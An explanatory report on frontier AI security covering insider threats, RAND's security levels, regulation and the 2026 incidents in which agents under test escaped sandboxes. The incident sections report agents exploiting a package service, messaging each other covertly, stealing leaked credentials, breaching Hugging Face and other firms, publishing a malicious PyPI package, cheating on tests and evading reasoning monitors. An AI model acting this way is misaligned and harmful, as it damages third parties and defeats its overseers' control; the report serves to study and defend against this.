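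The OpenAI case suggests a need for physical security measures. If the allegations are true, an engineer with no business in an executive conference room could walk in and plug something into the television. A lock that opens only for people invited to the meeting would make that harder, as would a camera outside the door and a television with its USB ports disabled. OpenAI was right to search its rooms regularly, because no list of approved visitors is perfect. It now also has reason to review unusual queries to its internal tools, such as repeated searches for where executives meet, though a newly hired assistant might make the same searches innocently.

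The best protection against sabotage would be to require a second person's approval for changes to shared training code and to use separate accounts that show who made each change. If ByteDance's explanation is accurate, a less expensive measure might also help, which is to give interns someone to complain to when they think their team allocates processors unfairly. A manager who hears about the complaint early may be able to resolve it.

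Monitoring can become discriminatory if investigators pursue an alert about a Chinese engineer and ignore the same alert about an American one. A company should write down in advance what triggers an investigation, and have someone outside the security team periodically check which employees were investigated after an alert and which were not. Rules based on conduct can also cover AI agents that have the same access as employees.

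## Research sandboxes that failed to contain models under test in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic also went beyond the access the laboratories had meant to give them, reaching the internet and breaking into other organisations' systems. Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack to decide what restrictions it needs. They run these tests in sandboxes, where the agents should be able to attack only practice targets.

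### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent worked in an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but could fetch software packages from a service on OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the controls were supposed to prevent unauthorised outside connections and let staff see what each model did on the network.

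The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service, which had its own internet connection. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. By then, most of the agents already had the right answers by cheating. They carried on because they believed the test also checked how they had found the answers, though OpenAI's version did not.

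METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. The dates below come from OpenAI's account.

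| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop. |
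| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out the package service. | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and rebuilt it. |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming. | OpenAI did not notice. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. |
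| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials. | OpenAI stopped the tests, connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face. |

OpenAI recognised that its own agents were responsible nine days after the breach began and about eight weeks after the first sighting in May. By then, Hugging Face had caught the attack itself and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported it to law enforcement.

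In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the warnings in May and June, which it disclosed five weeks later in a blog post and a technical report published the same day. The two accounts differ slightly. In the blog post, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report it said only that they "could have".

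The June alert was probably the best opportunity. On-call staff had already worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. But the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not know about the message board, so OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests two days after opening the incident.

The delay also put OpenAI at risk. From 13 July the agents turned to the company's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. They changed settings, which may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet, where human attackers could have found it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

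OpenAI then cut the research environment off from the package service. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the unreleased model behind most of the attack. It now puts risky research behind two separate layers of network controls, so a flaw in one service should no longer be enough to let an agent out. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI says meeting the new standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

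### Anthropic's tests and the shared contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three break-ins by the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

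These agents were working in test environments supplied by Irregular, a contractor that several AI developers use. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the agents could reach the internet without escaping.

In one test, the contractor had invented a target company whose name matched a real website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's automatic defences removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. Claude stole credentials from that system and used them to get further into the company's systems. Claude needed only basic techniques for the three break-ins, such as exploiting weak passwords.

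Anthropic later corrected this account. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a group of runs its first search had missed, including a fourth break-in from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The longer assessment also reports that the model that attacked the similarly named company deleted records there, which the July account does not mention.

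Anthropic also withdrew its claim that the models attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. It now thinks they tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real. It still believes that none of the break-ins would have happened in properly isolated environments.

US Representative Casar's office published a follow-up letter to Anthropic arguing that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter put the delay at roughly three months, counting from April, though it was about seven months counting from January.

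Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Its account matters because Anthropic was not its only affected customer. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at all three companies involved the same contractor. The OpenAI incident was presumably separate from the July test, which OpenAI ran on its own systems. A shared contractor can be useful because it learns from every customer's tests, but a mistake in its standard set-up can also affect every customer.

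### Models that use leaked keys

The attack on Hugging Face depended partly on credentials that other people had already exposed. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them for the other agents. Agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They stored data in one, relayed traffic through another and only read the contents of the remaining two.

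In September, OpenAI disclosed that its sandboxes had failed to contain models during training as well as testing. The company published six reports of misbehaviour, covering models that used leaked keys, uploaded data publicly and got around network limits (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

GitGuardian found that many leaked keys keep working for years because nobody cancels them. Until recently, the owner of an obscure key could hope that no thief would bother to look for it, but an agent stuck on a task may search for any key that might help, including one worth very little to a criminal. In the July attack, Hugging Face's users had leaked the keys, but Hugging Face suffered most of the damage.

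Agents also leave access keys behind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access for some of its hacking tests without telling them exactly how they could use it. OpenAI reports that in these tests its GPT-5.6 Sol model reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. A laboratory therefore has to find the accounts its agents opened and cancel their keys, as it would for a departing employee.

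### Why the tests had weaker protection

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that refusals would not hide how well the models could hack. But it could still have monitored the agents. Its monitors read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour, which would not have lowered the test score. OpenAI already monitored most of the coding agents its employees used, but not the agents in these tests. It seems to have treated the test environment as research equipment, even though its most capable hacking agents were running there.

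Researchers at OpenAI often modified internal tools without a security review, according to the former staff who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI says it had tested this sandbox. A review after each change might still have missed unknown flaws in the package service, but it could more easily have found that many separate test runs shared one login to it, which clearly violated the principle of least privilege. OpenAI could also have had its models attack the sandbox under supervision before using it, as Anthropic was already doing with some of its own sandboxes.

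Anthropic's problem was simpler to find, because somebody at either company could have tried to connect to an outside website from inside the test. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly. The split in responsibility probably made such checks less likely. Irregular supplied the environment and Anthropic supplied the model and the instructions, so each could assume the other had checked.

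Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It began in early April, before the July disclosures, and most teams had met their targets and returned to other work by early summer. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its engineers had concentrated on systems holding weights and customer data. The test environments held neither, so they looked unimportant, but an agent could use them to harm somebody else.

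Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to check that each task can be solved, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. Finally, it asks them to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. The instruction then still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake.

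### How far outsiders have checked the improvements

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. Responders are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The new monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, which is a lot for a company that competes on research speed.

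To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used its investigation of the incident to improve its monitoring, so the system should be good at recognising the same behaviour. The 30-minute figure may also count from a later escape, because agents first regained internet access about three days before the breach.

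In September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The sandbox had failed before, but this time staff found out while the training was still running.

In Anthropic's test of its own monitors, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious PyPI package, because the reasoning included an argument that the model's surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated it as sound.

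| Company's account | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|
| How OpenAI's agents behaved | Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. |
| The main findings of OpenAI's investigation | The security company CrowdStrike helped validate them while working for OpenAI's lawyers. |
| OpenAI's 30-minute and 15-minute alerts | No outside check announced |
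| Anthropic's four break-ins | METR has agreed to investigate, and Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI case. |
| Anthropic's transfer of engineers and its results | No outside check announced |

The METR and Redwood investigation was useful but narrow. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and aimed to understand the models' behaviour, not the staff's decisions. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first sighting in May and the attack on OpenAI's own cluster. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. METR relies on AI companies for access to their models, though it has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

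METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also speak to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information, so it could examine why nobody checked the connection.

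## Security levels: what developers have promised and what can be checked

METR could investigate the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies gave it access. No outsider appears to have published a similar check of how well a frontier developer protects its model weights and research overall. The public therefore has to rely mostly on developers' promises, some of which refer to RAND's security levels.

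### How RAND built its levels

RAND started by listing 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. It included an attack if it found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. Some attacks are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

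Experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for everyone up to crime syndicates and insiders but higher for states, so a developer needs to defend against them only at SL4 or SL5.

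The scores are less precise than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND also adjusted the levels in further rounds of discussion and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The table gives a few of the measures RAND lists.

| Level | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login for sensitive accounts; a log of who opens the weights; software updates on company devices, usually within two weeks |
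| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys for sensitive actions; a test break-in by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Software that lets researchers use the weights but makes copying them hard; two people's approval for changes to sensitive code; screening every six months for staff with access to the weights |
| SL4 | A limit on outgoing data built into the hardware; no phones or laptops near the machines that hold the weights; a security team of about 100 |
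| SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision for everyone who enters; hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it. RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

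Some of the measures concern security culture. At SL2, staff should be able to report a lost laptop easily and without blame. At SL4, the security team should be able to refuse requests from developers, product managers and executives, and the company should prioritize preventing leaks over speed. A company that tells worried staff that its tests must go ahead on schedule, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did, would not meet SL4 even if it had all the necessary equipment.

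### What a limit on outgoing data can stop

The limit on outgoing data is simple enough to work through with numbers. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a thief can send out 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second. The copy takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A thief could copy a 1,000-gigabyte model in one evening. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, the copy takes 1,000 days even if nobody notices the theft, and by then newer models will probably have overtaken the stolen one.

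A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND points out that a model can still work well with each of its numbers stored in only 4 bits. Many models also have partly separate components, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the developer stores each number in 16 bits, the two savings together shrink 1 terabyte to about 63 gigabytes. RAND therefore advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are on disk.

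The next table compares several limits. A page of text is about 3 kilobytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (100 gigabytes) | One page of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a connection of 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 100 days | About a quarter of a second |
| 5% of the full weights a year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 2 years | About 2 seconds |
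| 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for one server at SL3 | 285 years | 29 years | About 27 seconds |

A limit on outbound data rates that would make stealing the weights take decades would still let a page of text out in less than half a minute. If that page explains a better training method, it may be worth more to a rival than the weights, and a thief could also memorize it instead of copying it.

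Even for weights, the limit has to cover every route by which data can leave. One option RAND suggests for SL3 is to allow each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A single researcher would then need 83 years to take 1 terabyte, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or only two months for the reduced copy. At SL4 the limit applies to all connections together, which removes this weakness.

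Answers sent to customers also count as outgoing data. If a chat service with 100 million daily users could send out only 1 gigabyte a day, each user would get 10 bytes, or about two words. A developer would have to protect the machines that serve customers in some other way, for example with software that can return only the model's answers.

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each view could be right for different machines, since a research server can probably work within a limit that would shut down a popular product.

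### Protecting insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attacks on algorithmic insights. Most come from the earlier report, but six are new, including reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, drawing a researcher into conversation and learning from former employees. They also warn that a company's own AI tools, such as a coding assistant that can read all of its code, may reveal one team's methods to someone on another team who has no permission to see them.

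Their main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up the research so that few people know all of it. At level 2, teams informally limit sensitive work to people who need it. At level 3, the company defines its compartments, lists who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them. At level 4, it encrypts each compartment separately, so that a spy on the staff would get only one area of research. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

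The higher levels would change how researchers work and live. At level 4, the company restricts foreign travel, reviews what staff publish and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside machines. At level 5, it forbids remote work on the protected insights and may house researchers on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments would prevent.

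The experts consulted disagreed about some of the physical measures. Those from intelligence services mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted that they were worth the money. They disagreed much less about levels 1 and 2, which would hardly slow anyone's work. Level 2, for example, includes a proper exit procedure for departing staff, which would also suit a university group.

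### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2025, a group of security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force to work out how a developer could reach SL5, the highest security level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include AI companies' decision-makers, chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders. A year later, the group published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

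These dates are goals, and the draft is not binding. The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A company that waited until it needed SL5 would start on these too late.

Under the draft, a developer would train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. Only code that the company had tested and signed could run there, and researchers could not write and run programs inside an enclave as they went along. The hardware would limit outgoing data, but the draft gives no figure because each company would set its own limit according to the size of its models.

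Anything over the limit would have to leave on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make it impossible to train one model in several places at once, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. They offer the speculative idea of carrying a day's worth of updates between sites by hand.

The buildings would follow the applicable part of the US government's rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. These rules forbid wireless devices and nearly all windows, and they require shielding against stray radio signals. At least two people with the highest of five clearance levels would always have to be present and would escort everyone else.

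The draft also calls for AI processors that keep the weights secret from the host computer and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues say current products do not fully meet this requirement. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's main processor for some of the protection. Manufacturers need years to change a design, so developers would have to request these features early.

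Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. They treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a type of insider threat, but this version of their work includes no defences designed specifically for it. That gap has looked more serious since OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a research cluster in July.

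The contributors include Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The draft says that contributing does not imply agreement with all of it, so their involvement does not commit either company to adopting it. Each company would also decide for itself which models needed SL5. Whether any model justifies the cost depends on its capabilities, which the next section covers.

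### What companies promise

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not match RAND's. It put its ASL-3 protections into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's report, the protections aim to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect weights from theft. They include more than 100 security controls, such as two-person approval for access to the weights and an early version of a limit on outgoing data.

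The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and many insiders. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and a few other groups with similar abilities. On 14 May, eight days before the protections took effect, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request more access. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 offers less protection than SL3 against the people with the best opportunity to steal weights. Because Anthropic published these exclusions, outsiders can at least see which attackers the standard leaves out.

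Anthropic's earlier policy also contained a stronger commitment, described in its ASL-3 report, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

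The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the industry from the company's own plans. It introduces a safety roadmap, risk reports, and procedures for outside review of those reports. Anthropic kept these sections in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the roadmap and reports but noted that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It argued that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

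The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models whose capabilities OpenAI rates as "High". It lists measures such as access management, several layers of defence and independent security audits, but does not link them to RAND's levels, so a reader cannot tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, so these commitments may change.

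Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is easier to compare because it uses RAND's levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. But Google DeepMind presents these as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers do.

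All three companies therefore leave room to do less if their competitors do less. This is reasonable, because one developer's strong security does little for the public if a thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. But that leeway also gives each company an excuse to wait for the others, and the public has no agreed way to tell when competitors have done enough.

### What the law requires

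The European Union, California and New York have turned some of these promises into duties.

| Rule | Main security duty | Independent security audit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate protection for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on | Not required by the act; the code treats outside reviews as one way to check security |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights | Not required |
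| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Not required |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each company set its own goal. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the act, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

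California's law took effect in January 2026. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. This makes promises enforceable but gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A breach is easier to prove when a company has promised to limit outgoing data to a stated amount than when it has promised "appropriate safeguards."

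The rules also differ on whether a company has to report stolen weights. California requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Signatories to the EU code should report the theft of a model's weights to the authorities within days. Neither rule would necessarily have covered the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, because the hacker is not known to have reached any weights.

California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to commission a security audit.

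### Estimates of how secure developers are

In March 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report on AI risks that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI companies. Many of the technical staff privately believed that their employers' security could not stop a sophisticated attacker who made a sustained attempt at theft. Gladstone did not publish enough detail for readers to check these opinions, and the people most worried about security may have been the most willing to talk. The findings are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and Stuckey's arrival at OpenAI.

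Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a more specific estimate in a talk in May 2025 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She said most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have started on parts of SL4, while others were at a much lower level. She said the estimate was her own and "not publicly stated anywhere".

Thiergart knows the field well because her group works with developers' security staff. But she gave no company-by-company evidence, and she leads a project that would seem less urgent if companies were already secure. She also said that some researchers still had weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 forbids this, so any developer that allowed it had not fully met SL2. The estimate is well over a year old, and companies have moved many engineers to security work since then.

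Break-ins such as Hacktron's provide some evidence of a company's security level, but they do not establish it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company stops 90% of attacks by small professional teams. If 20 such teams try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. One successful break-in therefore does not rule out fairly good security. A company with poor security could also go a year without a known break-in if nobody capable tried.

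### What an independent audit could verify

An auditor with access to a developer's systems could answer some of these questions directly. At SL3, for example, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. An auditor could count the accounts with that permission, search the network for unauthorized copies, and check whether one person can change sensitive code alone. The auditor could also test a limit on outgoing data by trying to exceed it.

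Auditors can also try to break in. RAND recommends that at SL3 an outside team receive the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so it can test what an insider could do. At SL4, RAND recommends that the company also run a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself to an address on the internet. Such a test could have caught the open connection in Anthropic's hacking tests only if it had included the contractor's systems.

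The value of an audit depends heavily on which systems it covers. METR held an auditor's certificate when a thief stole its key, but the key was on a researcher's personal machine. An auditor who examined only the servers that hold a developer's weights could likewise miss its chat channels, sales software and test environments, where several of the known failures occurred. Controls can also change soon after an audit. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule days before an attacker published a malicious release.

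An audit would provide less evidence about a developer's protection against the most capable attackers. Few teams can imitate a foreign intelligence service, and RAND's experts disagreed about what would stop one. An auditor could confirm that a developer had put the SL5 measures in place without knowing whether they would work. The auditor also could not rule out an earlier theft that left no trace in the logs, or establish what former employees remember.

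Culture is hard to audit, but an auditor could check what managers did about each of a sample of staff warnings, or measure how long the company took to cancel leaked keys. Interviews would help if staff could speak without their managers present. People behave better when they know an auditor is watching, so records from before the audit would be more informative than what staff did during it.

Developers have good reasons not to publish every detail of their defences, since attackers would read them. An auditor could examine those details in confidence and publish a short statement giving the date of the assessment, the assets it covered, and the attackers the developer can probably stop. The statement should also list anything the developer refused to show, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can otherwise get a favourable result by limiting what the auditor sees.

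## Why the same lapse may cost more as systems become more capable

How much protection a model needs depends on what a thief could do with it. When LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, US senators worried about spam, fraud and malware. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Reuters report in Daily Sabah. A joint statement by the agency and other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

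The expected cost of a lapse is the chance that somebody exploits it multiplied by the damage they would then do:

expected cost = P(somebody exploits it) × damage

If a leaked key has a 2% chance of being misused, and misuse would cause $5 million of damage, the expected cost of the leak is $100,000. If better models make misuse ten times as likely and the damage ten times as large, the same leak has an expected cost of $10 million. These figures are invented, but there are five arguments that the cost of real lapses is rising too.

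### Running a stolen model without its safeguards

A developer's safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. If both premises are true, a theft permanently releases everything the model can do, so the possible harm grows with the model's abilities.

Someone who steals a model can use it without the developer's monitoring and, as Thiergart pointed out in her 2025 talk, can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Some stolen models would not need retraining. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, notes that developers keep versions without safeguards for their own tests. They also train some versions to be as dangerous as possible, to learn the worst that people could do with a released model.

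The main objection is that everybody will soon have a similar model anyway, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from January to late May 2026 the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. On this argument, a theft would bring the harm forward by only four months.

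Epoch AI reached this figure with a generous test. It combined many benchmarks into one score and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the results. If the open model had to score higher outright, the gap would be six months. Epoch AI adds that the real gap may be even longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best models. A thief inside a developer's network could take an unreleased model, which would be further ahead of the open ones.

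The gap also varies by skill. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was still "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

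A few months can matter a great deal to a bank replacing its encryption or a software company fixing its products. But the objection holds for older models, because guarding their weights achieves little once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous skills. A developer can therefore keep its strictest controls for its newest models and relax them as open models catch up.

### Losing the lead that makes caution affordable

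A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its newest model may want to stop and fix it. Stopping is practical only while the developer is ahead, because otherwise a less careful rival will release something similar first. If a security lapse lets the rival steal the work it was missing, the developer can lose the lead that gave it time to fix the flaw.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main race. A developer with a five-month lead could spend three months on extra testing and still release its model first. If a thief passes four months' worth of its work to a rival, the lead shrinks to one month, and the same tests would leave the developer two months behind.

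A thief still needs computing power and staff to use a stolen training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but the figure excluded earlier research. Analysts estimated that the company had spent around $1.6 billion on servers.

Most criminals lack the servers and engineers to become competitors, but a company like DeepSeek already has them. Such a company is also the most likely to threaten a leading developer. A thief who steals a model's weights needs even fewer resources, because they only have to run the model.

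The weakest premise may be that a developer would use its lead to slow down. If it would not, protecting that lead does little for safety. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead. This suggests that a lead matters to its decision, but does not commit it to pausing when it has one. OpenAI slowed its research in 2026, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### What a year of stolen insights would save

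RAND's eight-month halving time for the computing power that models need allows a rough estimate of how much a well-equipped rival would gain. The share still needed after *t* months of progress is:

share still needed = (1/2)^(t/8)

A thief who takes everything the victim learned in the past year needs (1/2)^(12/8), or about 35%, of the computing power otherwise required. That would cut the cost of a $300 million training run to about $106 million, a saving of about $194 million.

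A year of stolen insights would save a rival the same percentage of the cost of a larger training run, so the saving in dollars grows as runs become more expensive. On a $3 billion run, it would be about $1.9 billion. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year. Training costs rise more slowly because computing gets cheaper over time, but an overheard research meeting is still worth more to a rival when the next model costs more to train.

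The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. An earlier summary by Epoch AI gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, while the published version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The published interval is wider even though a 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% one, so the published estimate is much less certain.

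| Halving time | Computing power still needed after a year of insights | Cost of a $300 million run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6% | $5 million |
| 5 months | 19% | $57 million |
| 8 months | 35% | $106 million |
| 14 months | 55% | $166 million |
| 22 months | 69% | $206 million |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

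The savings probably also depend on the size of the thief's training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from the same period in small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. The researchers attribute much of the difference to methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a hypothetical method that halves the computing power needed for a tiny run and cuts it a thousandfold for a huge one.

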